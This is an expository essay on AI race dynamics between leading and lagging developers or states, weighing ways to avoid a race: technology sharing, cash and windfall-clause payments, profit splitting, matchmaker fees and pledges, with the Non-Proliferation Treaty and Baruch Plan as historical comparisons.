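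If the loss from coming second is 1 instead of 4, the laggard is easier to satisfy. Even at a gap of 1, the deal is worth 23.5 to it and racing only 21.0. But the leader also has less to lose from being overtaken. Avoiding a race is now worth only 7.38 to the leader at a gap of 1, and less at any larger gap. The leader would still lose 8.55 by sharing, so at these lower stakes it won't share, and the states race at every gap.

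Higher stakes can also prevent a deal. If the loss from coming second is 8, the leader is willing to share at gaps of up to 3, but the laggard will accept a deal only at a gap of 3 or more. Two states at a gap of 2 would have made a deal at the original stakes but would now race. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds another disadvantage of high stakes. In its model, firms make intermediate breakthroughs privately and choose whether to reveal them, and very large rewards for winning can discourage them from revealing what they have found.

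The value of ordinary discoveries matters at least as much. If the other numbers stay as in the original example, a distant laggard gives up when a unit of knowledge is worth less than about 0.33, because its research then costs more than it can expect to gain. Between 0.33 and 0.5, the leader will share however far ahead it is. Above 0.5, a leader that is far enough ahead stops sharing, and above about 1.03, the two sides won't both cooperate, whatever the gap between them. The example uses 0.9, so a rise of about 15% would prevent a deal.

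Nobody knows where the real competitors fall in the model. For example, no one has converted the American lead over China from months into the model's units, or estimated how much a typical discovery is worth compared with avoiding second place. The lesson is that a leader shouldn't assume pulling further ahead will make its offer more attractive or its promise more believable.

### When one side cannot see the other

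Stafford and Trager also examine what happens if one of the states can cheat in secret. They solve these versions numerically, so their results describe only the cases they tried.

In the first version, the leader cannot see whether the laggard does research. A laggard that cheats by researching in secret may reach TAI first if the research goes well, and if it goes badly, the technology the leader shares keeps it from falling further behind. However, the laggard still has to pay for the research and cannot make much use of a discovery without revealing it. A failure also exposes the cheating and ends the deal.

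For some parameter values, cheating pays, so the leader refuses to share. In other cases the laggard has no reason to cheat even without monitoring, such as when TAI is probably a long way off, or when failures are very likely or very harmful. Sometimes the expense of research alone deters the laggard from cheating, because the leader will give it the same basic discoveries for free.

In the second version, the laggard can't see when the leader makes a discovery, so it can no longer demand a unit for each one. Instead, the leader hands over one unit on a fixed schedule, and the laggard treats a missed delivery as a breach.

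The schedule cannot keep the gap constant, because discoveries come at random. Suppose the leader has a 20% chance of a discovery in each period and hands over a unit every five periods. On average it makes one discovery between deliveries, but 33% of the time it makes none and the gap shrinks, and about 26% of the time it makes more than one and the gap grows. If the gap starts at 2 and the leader makes no discoveries before the third delivery is due, it has nothing left to give. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating, so the deal collapses even though the leader did not cheat.

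Stafford and Trager find that a scheduled deal can still work if discoveries are moderately frequent, moderately valuable, and individually unlikely to lead to TAI. They also argue that a leader would struggle to profit from hidden discoveries, because selling products based on them would reveal them. That argument is weaker for an AI developer that keeps its best system for its own research.

These results show that a deal can survive even when one state cannot observe the other's conduct at all. But neither version covers the case in which both states hide their conduct, as rivals that distrust each other may do. Stafford and Trager expect that a real agreement would often need some way to detect cheating on a large scale.

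### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Their historical case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. It has five recognised nuclear weapons states, and the other members promise not to acquire such weapons. Civilian nuclear technology corresponds to the model's basic knowledge, and the bomb corresponds to TAI.

The United States had at first followed a policy of secrecy. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 effectively banned the release of sensitive information even about industrial uses of nuclear energy, according to the Arms Control Association. By 1963, President Kennedy was warning that the number of countries with nuclear weapons could rise greatly within a decade.

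By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid anyone to pass nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Their draft offered those countries very little in return. Many objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, and said they would not join without compensation. They wanted guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology, and for the nuclear powers to give up their arsenals eventually. In 1958, American intelligence had judged some of the objectors capable of building a bomb within ten years.

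The superpowers began making concessions in the second half of 1967. Article III of the treaty requires non-nuclear states to accept IAEA inspection, but bars inspections from hampering their economic or technological development. Article IV commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes.

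Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. The nuclear powers made concessions because several countries were close to a bomb, and most of the others accepted because they were not very close and wanted help with nuclear energy.

*Into the bargain*, a dissertation on nuclear diplomacy between 1958 and 1970, offers an alternative to the first half of that explanation. It agrees that the have-nots wrote their preferences into the treaty, but attributes their influence to the failure of earlier efforts, to parallel talks on a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, and to the superpowers' need for broad international consent to make the treaty legitimate. Even a country with no prospect of a bomb could withhold its consent. If the need for legitimacy gave the have-nots much of their influence, a laggard may be able to win concessions without posing a threat, which the model does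 not allow for.

Swango (2014) rejects the idea that the treaty traded technology for restraint. As *The IAEA Solution* reports his argument, the United States did not commit in 1968 to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and it was willing to share nuclear technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to getting the non-nuclear states to sign, whatever Washington intended. Swango himself describes non-aligned states and American allies demanding something in exchange.

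Both can be right, because a promise can persuade states to sign even if it is worth little. Joining the treaty gained a country little if it could buy reactors without joining. Gibbons (2020), an article whose abstract the Belfer Center has published, describes how this changed. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers began to demand that recipients join non-proliferation agreements. From her case studies of how governments decided, Gibbons concludes that nuclear technology was an effective way to persuade states to join. The treaty looks more like the model's bargain after 1974 than in 1968, because suppliers had begun to withhold technology from states that refused the terms.

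By 2000, the treaty had 187 parties, according to the U.S. Department of State's *NPT Article IV* (2000).

### Whether civilian aid spread the bomb

Civilian aid can also help a country build weapons. Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided 21 tons of heavy water for it. The reactor was ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium, and the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* calls it a turning point for India's nuclear ambitions. The deal predated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India never joined, so it shows the danger of the technology more than a flaw in the treaty's terms.

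*The IAEA Solution* cites three statistical studies: Kroenig (2009) on sensitive nuclear assistance, Fuhrmann (2009) on civilian cooperation agreements, and Brown and Kaplow (2014) on the IAEA's own technical aid. Together, they suggest that countries that receive nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons and eventually to acquire them. However, Fuhrmann found that countries that sign the NPT are less likely to start a weapons programme.

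Neither pattern proves cause and effect. A government already considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor, and a government that doesn't want a bomb loses little by signing a promise not to build one. But if both effects are real, the help makes a weapon easier to build, while the promise attached to it makes an attempt less likely. A supplier that gives the technology without getting the promise therefore raises the risk of a weapon and gets nothing to offset it.

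Fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than people expected in the 1960s. About 40 have had the ability, and nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think that civilian nuclear assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to renounce nuclear weapons, but they also credit alliances in which a nuclear power protects its partners. A protected country gives up much less by renouncing them. A laggard in AI would have no equivalent protection unless the leader, or someone else, could protect it from the consequences of coming second.

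The NPT also failed to stop North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* describes how this and the long dispute over Iran have damaged confidence in the system. Yet the other members kept cooperating after North Korea's breach. In the model, a single breach sends both states back to racing for ever. The NPT has survived breaches because it has many members, so the rest can punish one of them and keep cooperating with each other.

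The leaders' side of the bargain is also in some doubt. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, and Chatham House calls it one of the most contested treaty provisions in international politics. Non-nuclear states originally had some leverage over this promise, because the treaty was due for renewal after 25 years. At the 1995 conference they agreed to extend it indefinitely, so they could no longer threaten to let it lapse, although each could still leave. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of that conference, argues that the American delegation outmanoeuvred its opponents and that the United States effectively took control of the system.

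### What the bargain requires of AI

To trade technology for restraint, the leader needs knowledge that is valuable enough to attract the laggard and harmless enough to hand over. Such knowledge is easy to find in the model, because knowledge comes in identical units and the leader gives away only old ones. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, objects to treating shared knowledge as an amount. She argues that knowledge consists of evidence and a way of interpreting it, so what a recipient learns depends on which part it receives and how it receives it.

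The nuclear case supports her objection. A reactor and a bomb are different machines, but the methods for making reactor fuel can also produce the material for a weapon. The NPT's promise of peaceful exchange therefore had not settled whether countries should have fuel-making technology. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* examines American attempts to get countries to do without it, which took threats as well as rewards.

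The line may be harder to draw in AI, because a method that makes training cheaper helps in building an AI system for hospitals and a dangerous one alike. Safety tests, security practices and ways of operating a system reliably are better candidates for sharing, and Stafford and Trager include this kind of knowledge among the things a leader could share. But a laggard that wants to catch up may not value them enough to stop racing. Giving the laggard access to finished products would be safer for the leader than sharing the research behind them, but it would make the laggard dependent on the leader and weaken its threat to race.

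The leader must also be able to withhold what it offers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and learns from the leader even without an agreement, as ideas spread between developers. In Gan's calibration, this *diffusion* closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan derives the 81% from assumptions about the lag and the time needed to catch up, rather than measuring it. If the true figure is anywhere near as high, the leader has much less to offer, because the follower will soon have most of it anyway, and open-weight models weaken the leader's position further.

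Leakage helps a deal in one way, by keeping the laggard close enough that the leader stays interested in an agreement. But if the laggard breaks its promise, the leader can punish it only by cutting off knowledge that does not leak. A leader that wants to offer technology in return for restraint therefore has to protect some of that technology from theft and imitation first.

The laggard must still be able to race after years of not racing. The model assumes that a state that has done no research for 20 periods can restart in the next at the usual cost. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms and assumes the opposite, that a firm that stops development has stopped for good because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would be too expensive. If that is closer to the truth, the gap in knowledge could stay constant while the laggard's threat to race weakened,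 and the leader would eventually have no reason to keep sharing.

A laggard could protect itself against the leader breaking the deal by keeping its researchers employed on permitted work. Stafford and Trager note that a real agreement could allow this, as the NPT does. They cite a 2004 United Nations report that counted at least 40 countries with the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice. The treaty had left its members able to break it, which gave the nuclear powers a reason to keep their side. However, a laggard with a full staff and plenty of computing power could also cheat more easily.

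The model has only two players, which makes promises simpler than they would be in practice. A leader may be two units ahead of one rival, which in the example would accept the deal, and one unit ahead of another, which would refuse it. The leader would also have to worry that the first rival would pass on what it received. Stafford and Trager argue that the NPT was in essence a deal between two groups, but the aims of the five nuclear powers differed much more than treating them as a single player implies.

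A larger limitation is that the bargain restrains only the laggard. The leader continues its research at the same speed and reaches TAI about as soon as it would in a race. In the model, reaching TAI also carries no danger of its own beyond the loss to whoever comes second. Stafford and Trager plausibly expect that a leader without a competitor would feel less pressure to neglect safety, but they do not model this. If the main danger is that the leader loses control of its own system, technology sharing can help only by bringing the laggard into an agreement, which would still need rules for the leader.

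### The discovery that the leader keeps

In the model, the leader inevitably keeps the last discovery to itself. Once the leader has TAI, the laggard can no longer threaten it with a race, so the leader has no reason to share anything. The NPT is a poor guide here because, although the nuclear powers already had the bomb when they signed and went on sharing civilian technology for decades, other countries could still have built bombs worth having. Once the leader has TAI, a laggard might be unable to build its own or gain anything by doing so.

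In the example, the laggard signs anyway because its loss of 4 per period is probably far in the future and racing at a gap of 2 would be unlikely to prevent that loss. The laggard would race instead if it expected to lose more than about 5.8 per period. A laggard that believes the leader will dominate it after TAI may expect to lose much more than that.

A promise about what happens after TAI would therefore be very valuable. Suppose the leader could, at no loss to itself, convince the laggard that coming second would mean losing only 1, while the leader still expected to lose 4 if overtaken. Both would then accept the deal at a gap of 1 as well as at a gap of 2.

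That promise is hard to make credible. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws lessons from role-playing exercises about AI races, considers a case in which China promises that, if it develops radically transformative AI first, it will let Western states develop their own. The paper concludes that the safeguards against China breaking its word would have to be very robust and include technical measures built into the AI systems themselves. Rivals would have to design those measures together and oversee the systems' development to confirm that the measures were in place. A leader that accepted such terms would give up some of its control before transformative AI arrived, and the rival that was behind could still refuse to sign.

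## Paying rivals in money or shares of profit

A leader that pays its rival in money can keep its discoveries to itself and doesn't have to work out which of them are safe to share. Stafford and Trager test this option in an extension of their race model in *The IAEA Solution*. The leader transfers wealth instead of technology, and in return the laggard does no research.

Under this arrangement the gap no longer stays constant. The leader shares none of its new discoveries, so the laggard falls further behind with each one. As the gap grows, the leader has less to fear from a race, and the most it is willing to pay falls.

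When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up research even if nobody pays it. Suppose this happens at a gap of 5. The leader will stop paying once it gets there, so a laggard at a gap of 4 knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments. If the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, the laggard can expect only 2.5 more payments. It may do better to start racing while it still has some chance of winning. But then a leader at a gap of 3 knows that its money will buy only a short delay, so it may stop paying even earlier. The laggard can foresee that too, and the same reasoning can apply at every earlier stage, so that the two never make a deal.

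The deal can still hold when discoveries come slowly. If the leader has a 5% chance of a discovery each period, a laggard at a gap of 4 can expect 20 more payments and may prefer to keep collecting them.

Stafford and Trager find that some conditions allow both kinds of deal, some allow only cash and some allow only technology sharing. Only technology sharing works when discoveries come quickly but TAI is probably a long way off. Under a cash deal, quick discoveries widen the gap between the leader and its rivals, which soon ends the deal. They don't affect the gap when the leader shares its technology. With TAI far away, the sharing deal also lasts long enough to be worth keeping.

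The earlier numerical example suggests how cash can work where sharing technology fails. When a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9, a leader that is very far ahead refuses to share. But even a hopelessly distant laggard would gain about 2.2 per period from its own research, while the leader would lose about 3.7 through accidents and lost exclusivity. A payment of 3 per period would therefore suit both. Sharing technology would take about the same amount from the leader on average, but the leader would have to give up 8.55 at once after each discovery, and it would rather accept a race. Cash can be paid in smaller amounts, so the leader never has as much to gain by stopping.

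A cash deal also becomes more stable over time, because a laggard that has fallen far behind is less likely to rejoin the race if circumstances change. However, the laggard also becomes less able to respond if the leader misses a payment. In some of Stafford and Trager's cases, cash only postpones the race. The leader pays for a while and then stops, and both states race until one reaches TAI.

### The Windfall Clause

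The leader could instead promise a share of its future profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that exceed a substantial fraction of the world's total economic output. A firm that thinks such profits are unlikely expects to give up little by signing.

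Money paid under the clause would go to good causes, not to rivals. The clause could still make a race less intense, because the winner would keep less and the loser would have less to fear. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. The delay is also a problem for a lagging developer, which would have to hold back for years before learning whether the promise would be kept.

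Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The winner donates a share *p* of the prize. *Donation enmity*, *d*, measures how much the firms dislike this use of the money. At 0 they value a donation as highly as winning the money themselves, and at 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster. The firms then behave as if their enmity were not *e* but

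*e*′ = *e*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *pd*).

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*′, again capped at 1. The table applies this to the earlier example, where the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.8, and adds a donation enmity of 0.4.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Disaster risk | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 60% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
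| 83% | 0.2 | 0% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Although neither firm has promised to be careful, at a pledge of 83% the leader takes complete precautions because it can still win, and the laggard no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to overtake. Bova and colleagues find that the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe is also best for the leader, provided the firms do not dislike the donations too much. In this example, the leader gains from some pledge as long as the donation enmity is below 0.8.

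Firms could also sign before anyone knows who will lead, but they would then have to pledge the whole prize to guarantee complete safety, because the race might turn out to be very close. Bova and colleagues' main case has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. Without a clause, the average risk of disaster is 23%. A full pledge removes this risk, and the firms expect to gain if their donation enmity is below about 0.4.

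The clause becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, firms would sign as long as their enmity towards the donation was below about 0.67. This limit is higher than their enmity towards one another, so they would sign even if they somewhat preferred a rival's victory to the donation.

These results rest on several assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can gain by staying out while the others commit. Only one firm can win the prize, which can be divided like money, and no firm can win it without risking a disaster.

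In the main case that Bova and colleagues model, the leader would often do better without the clause once firms learn their positions. This casts doubt on their argument that the clause is credible because firms will rarely want to leave, though they allow that the leader may want to renegotiate. With a donation enmity of 0.4, a full pledge leaves the winner with 0.6. A leader that is ahead by more than 0.3 would do better with no clause, and under the model's assumptions this happens 72% of the time. It might accept a smaller pledge. But if its lead is 0.5 or more, which happens 56% of the time, it can take complete precautions and still win, so any pledge would only reduce its payoff. Its departure would not make that race more dangerous, but the laggard would lose the payout it had been counting on.

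### Who could collect from the winner

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner pays what it pledged. In the example with the 83% pledge, a winner that broke its promise would have a payoff of 1 instead of 0.67. If firms doubt that the winner will pay, the clause has less effect on them while they are still racing. If both firms think there is a 50% chance that the winner would pay, an 83% pledge has the same effect as a 42% pledge that is certain to be kept, and the risk of disaster is 64% instead of zero.

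O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law allows a firm to take on this obligation. But someone would still have to collect the money, and they warn that a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues repeat this warning.

The winner's home government could most plausibly collect the money, since it can tax the firm, seize its assets and imprison its managers. But that government may prefer to keep the money at home, and a foreign rival has no reason to expect its help. Other governments could threaten to close their markets to the winner, but this would matter only if the winner still needed customers abroad. The clause is therefore most believable if AI makes a company very rich but not so powerful that governments can't force it to pay.

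### Splitting the gains equally

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the last stage of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human mental tasks. Either of two players can deploy it first. *V* is the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *D* what a catastrophe costs each player, *I* the cost of deployment and *S* the share of the value that goes to the player that moves second. The expected payoffs are

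- first mover: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- second mover: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. The player therefore prefers to go first whenever (1 − 2*S*)π*V* is greater than *I*.

Suppose AGI is worth 50 and has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player 200, deployment costs 10 and the winner takes everything. The first mover expects to lose 10 and the second mover expects to lose 40, so each player rushes to deploy a system that it expects to make it worse off. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe raises these expected losses to 50 and 80, so going first is still better. Tan calls the range of AGI values for which this happens the *suicide region*. Here it runs from 12.5 to 62.5, or to 112.5 if a catastrophe costs twice as much.

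An equal split of the gains removes the motive for going first. In the original example, the first mover would expect to lose 30 and the second mover 20, so each would rather wait. A 44% share for the second mover is enough to eliminate the suicide region at these values. The players would then deploy only if AGI were worth more than 112.5, the point above which their combined gains exceed their combined expected losses.

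With an exactly equal split, the first mover always ends up 10 behind because it alone pays for deployment. So each player might wait for the other to deploy, even when the system is perfectly safe. Tan accepts this risk because the players can recover from a delay but perhaps not from a catastrophe.

The players in this model gain nothing by waiting unless their rival waits too. If neither player in the example deployed, both would get zero, which is better than any of the outcomes above. Roussel and colleagues let each state respond to the other's pause, and find that both stop if the catastrophe would be bad enough. But in Tan's model, the race is already under way, and a player that waits just lets its rival go first. Whether the size of the catastrophe matters therefore depends on whether one side's restraint can influence the other's.

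The cancellation also requires both players to be equally safe. Suppose each believes its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. Even with an equal split, each expects to lose 18.75 by going first and 20 by going second, so both rush again. This worry is realistic because, according to Tan, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified racing by claiming that they would develop AGI more safely than their rivals.

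Tan suggests sharing the prize through the Windfall Clause, but a donation to good causes gives the second mover a share only if it benefits from those causes. Splitting the prize directly avoids this problem, but Tan assumes that the first mover will pay. Tan separately proposes that a developer deposit money with an independent custodian before deployment, and lose the deposit if it deploys without a safety certificate. Because the custodian already holds the money, nobody has to collect it from a winner.

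A deposit could back a promise to share profits in the same way. But the leader can deposit only wealth it already has, and the future prize may be many times larger. Tan concedes that the ideal deposit against a catastrophe, twice its cost to each player, is more than any company or state could afford. A developer close to dominance might also be willing to forfeit a smaller deposit.

### Fees on joint projects

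*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a scheme meant to work without an enforcer, because windfall clauses need an authority that can coerce developers and no such authority exists worldwide. An independent matchmaker would pair developers for joint projects, such as sharing data or computing power. It would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

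Developers would join because it is expensive to find a compatible partner, agree who owns the results and check that the partner complies. They would pay the matchmaker as long as its fee was lower than both those costs and the gain from the project. Two developers that had met this way could each save half a fee by making their next deal privately, but the matchmaker could then exclude them from all later deals, which would usually be worth far more.

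Joint projects also speed up AI development and leave less time for safety research. Kapelko therefore sets each project's fee equal to the extra damage the project is expected to cause, which economists call a *Pigouvian tax*. The fees pay for safety research, which raises the chance of safe deployment until the suicide region closes. If safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by only about 29%.

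The developers pay as they go, so nobody has to rely on the eventual winner's promise. But the mechanism works only if the research makes AI safer without also making it more capable. If the two effects overlap too much, no number of deals can close the suicide region before the leading developer is ready to deploy. Kapelko proposes measuring the overlap for every grant, but concedes that some kinds of alignment research have no agreed test.

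The matchmaker also cannot replace profit sharing entirely. In Kapelko's formula, if the winner takes everything, the suicide region remains as long as there is any risk. With the costs from Tan's example, a 10% share for the second mover would eliminate the region only once deployment had a 99.4% chance of being safe, while a 40% share would do so at 90%. Rivals in hostile countries might not be able to use the matchmaker, since export controls already prevent most joint research between American and Chinese developers. Kapelko sees it mainly as a system for developers whose governments allow them to cooperate.

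### What the laggard has left if the leader stops paying

| Form of payment | What the laggard has left | The leader's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | All the money and its full ability to race | The laggard takes the money and races |
| Instalments | Past payments and a threat to race that weakens as the gap grows | The laggard uses the payments to prepare for a race |
| Equity in the leader | Shares and a legal claim, if a court will uphold it | The laggard sells the shares and races |
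| Access through an interface | Whatever it built or learned while it had access | The laggard learns enough to catch up |

As in the earlier example of payments, a lump sum leaves the leader exposed and instalments leave the laggard exposed.

Equity is different because the laggard already owns its share of the prize. Suppose that in Armstrong and colleagues' example the laggard owned half of the leader and could do better only by winning the race alone. Its stake would make losing less bad for it, so the leader could raise its safety level from 0.25 to 0.5 and still win. The risk of disaster would fall from 75% to 50%, and the leader's payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.30 even after giving half the prize away. A 75% stake would eliminate the risk and leave the leader with 0.40, but it's hard to imagine the founders of a leading AI company agreeing to that.

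A leader could reduce the value of the laggard's stake by issuing new shares, refusing to pay dividends or moving its best technology to another company. Contracts can forbid this where courts are reliable. The agreement would also have to stop the laggard from selling its shares, because it would then have money to race and no further interest in the leader's success. Equity is therefore a reasonable choice for two companies under the same legal system but a poor one for rival states, because a government can quickly confiscate a foreign rival's shares.

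Access through an interface lets the laggard use the leader's AI without learning how it works. *The IAEA Solution* mentions this option but doesn't model it. The laggard may earn a lot from products built on the leader's system, but the leader can switch off its access at any time. If the leader does so after the laggard has let its own research decline, the laggard will be worse off than if it had received nothing. The laggard could protect itself by keeping its own models usable as a replacement, but this would be expensive.

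Between states, then, none of these payments gives much protection unless the laggard keeps the ability to race. To do so, it would need to keep paying for its own researchers and computers during the agreement, so some of the leader's money would in effect help preserve the threat that the leader was paying to avoid.

### Paying firms to be dangerous

Paying dangerous rivals to accept safety rules gives firms a reason to become dangerous. A laggard might work harder before the negotiations to get a larger payment, and an outsider might enter the race just to receive an offer. If the payments ever stopped, the added competitors would make the race more dangerous.

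The number of newcomers a payment attracts depends on its size. Suppose an existing laggard values racing at 15, and a newcomer would expect the same from racing but must first spend money to enter. If the leader pays 16, it attracts only newcomers with entry costs between 15 and 16, because those with lower costs would have entered anyway. If it pays 30, it attracts those with costs between 15 and 30. The leader should therefore pay little more than racing is worth to the laggard, but it doesn't know that figure, and the laggard has a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

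The leader could limit payments to firms that were already competing on a certain date. This would discourage newcomers if they believed it. But once a newcomer had become a real threat, the leader would have the same reason to pay it as any other rival, so the cut-off is another promise the leader may want to break. The promise could be more credible if a contract with the existing laggards required their consent before anyone new was paid, since the laggards would not want to share the money.

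A leading developer could also give money without basing the amount on how much of a threat a rival poses. The Windfall Clause's donations and Kapelko's research fund work this way, so they give nobody a reason to enter the race. The drawback is that a capable and hostile laggard receives nothing extra for holding back, even though its agreement may matter most.

Stafford and Trager suggest a third approach for future research, in which a wealthy outsider who cares about safety offers to fund whichever developer is safest. If the offer is credible, the others may avoid reckless work for fear of facing a better-funded rival, and the outsider may never have to spend anything. This offer is easier to believe than a threat by the outsider to start a reckless project, which would defeat the outsider's own purpose. But the outsider would need enough money to change the result of the race and a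 way to tell which developer was safest.

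## Giving rivals a hold over the leader

Payments and shared technology leave the laggard relying on the leader to keep delivering. The leader can make a stronger promise by giving up some of its freedom, so that breaking its word would mean losing something valuable or needing someone else's cooperation. It has to do this while it still needs the laggard's signature.

### Pledges that the leader would lose

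Rulers once exchanged relatives as hostages to secure treaties. Economists use "hostage" to mean anything valuable that a party stands to lose if it breaks a promise. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, links such promises to irreversible, specialised investments, which lose much of their value if the relationship ends. A leader might make such an investment by building a data centre in a lagging rival's country to serve customers there.

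In the earlier example, the leader would save about 17 by breaking its promise to pay its rival next year. Suppose it has pledged an asset worth 20 and has a 90% chance of losing it after a breach. Breaking the promise would then cost it 18 on average, so it would keep the promise. If the chance of losing the asset were only 50%, the asset would have to be worth more than 34 to have the same effect.

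The leader can still use a pledged data centre while it keeps its promise, so it can pledge much more than it could afford to pay. Pledging is also some evidence that the leader intends to keep its promise, because a leader that planned to cheat would expect to lose the asset.

However, a laggard that holds the pledge and wants to keep it has a reason to invent a breach. A data centre that only the leader's engineers can operate gives it less reason to do so than a warehouse of standard chips, but is also worth less as compensation if the leader does cheat. Having an independent custodian hold the pledge avoids the problem if both sides trust the custodian.

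A fixed pledge, like the deposit Tan proposed, loses force as the leader grows. The leader could instead promise to keep a third of its computing power in countries able to shut it off, so that the pledge grows with the leader. This works better for hardware than for software, which the leader can copy and take home before breaking the agreement.

### Votes for the weaker parties

A medieval ruler who wanted foreign merchants to visit had to convince them that he would not seize their goods. If he took one merchant's cargo, worth 10, he might lose only that merchant's taxes of 1 a year. But if a guild could persuade fifty such merchants to stay away, he would lose 50 a year. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, conclude that rulers had good reason to encourage guilds, because a guild made a ruler's promise believable.

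Trade rose when guilds formed, which fits the theory that they protected merchants. If they had been cartels, as the rival explanation holds, trade should have fallen. But trade might have been growing for other reasons, and guilds often did turn into cartels where they survived after states could protect merchants without them. A leader that gives laggards a vote runs a similar risk, because they could use it to extract favours unrelated to safety.

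John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) applies similar reasoning to states that have just won a major war. The winner can build institutions that give weaker states a say in its decisions. It gives up some chances to exploit its power, and in return the weaker states accept an order that may keep serving the winner's interests after its advantage has faded. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945. The weaker states have a hold over the winner because they can withdraw their cooperation, so the hold lasts as long as the winner needs their trade, territory or consent.

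The leader can go further and hand the dangerous work itself to an organisation that it does not control.

| Device | What the leader surrenders | Who can trigger the penalty | If the leader becomes far stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | An asset, if it breaks its promise | The custodian, or the rival holding the asset | Weakens unless the pledge grows too |
| Votes or vetoes | The power to decide certain matters alone | Members with enough votes to block a decision, or who withdraw their cooperation | Holds while the leader needs the members |
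| Third-party control | Possession of plants, computers or materials | The organisation's managers, by refusing access | Holds until the leader can seize or replace them |

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed to hand the technology to an international organisation. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the proposal to a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who did not think inspections alone could prevent cheating. Their plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, called for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant, while countries could use safer materials for power and research.

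The consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants across several countries. If the agreement collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory, no country would be left far behind. This would give each country some protection against a breach, without relying on anyone's promise.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to represent the United States at the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch left more of the industry in private hands and added swift punishment for violators. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech of 14 June. He left the exact stages to the Authority's charter, but the order was roughly this:

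1. Countries adopt a charter for the Authority.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
3. Countries hand over their dangerous plants as each stage requires.
4. Once the controls work and penalties are in place, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and gives the Authority its remaining know-how.

Baruch wanted to leave the bombs until last because a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union could have made the same argument about giving up its secrets. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Russians' only bargaining advantage was that the Americans didn't know about their atomic progress or their uranium. Under the plan, the Russians would have had to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe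 call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have left after the survey having given up very little. The United States might also have learned from the survey where its bombers should strike.

One remedy is to exchange concessions in small matching steps, so that neither side has much to gain by quitting at any point. If each side's concessions are worth 10 to the other and both deliver them in ten equal parts, neither is ever more than 1 ahead. But a map of secret plants is hard to hand over in parts. Dismantling the American arsenal one bomb at a time would also have shown the Soviet Union how weak the American threat was. In January 1946 the United States had about seven bombs, while a group of its own war planners assumed 196.

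An official American plan from December 1945 allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Overlapping the stages might have made it easier to balance the two sides' concessions, but each side would have been less certain that the other had finished the earlier stage.

### The argument over the veto

Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a Security Council decision to punish a country. Baruch wanted to remove this veto in cases where someone had violated the atomic agreement. He estimated that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, which left no time for long debates.

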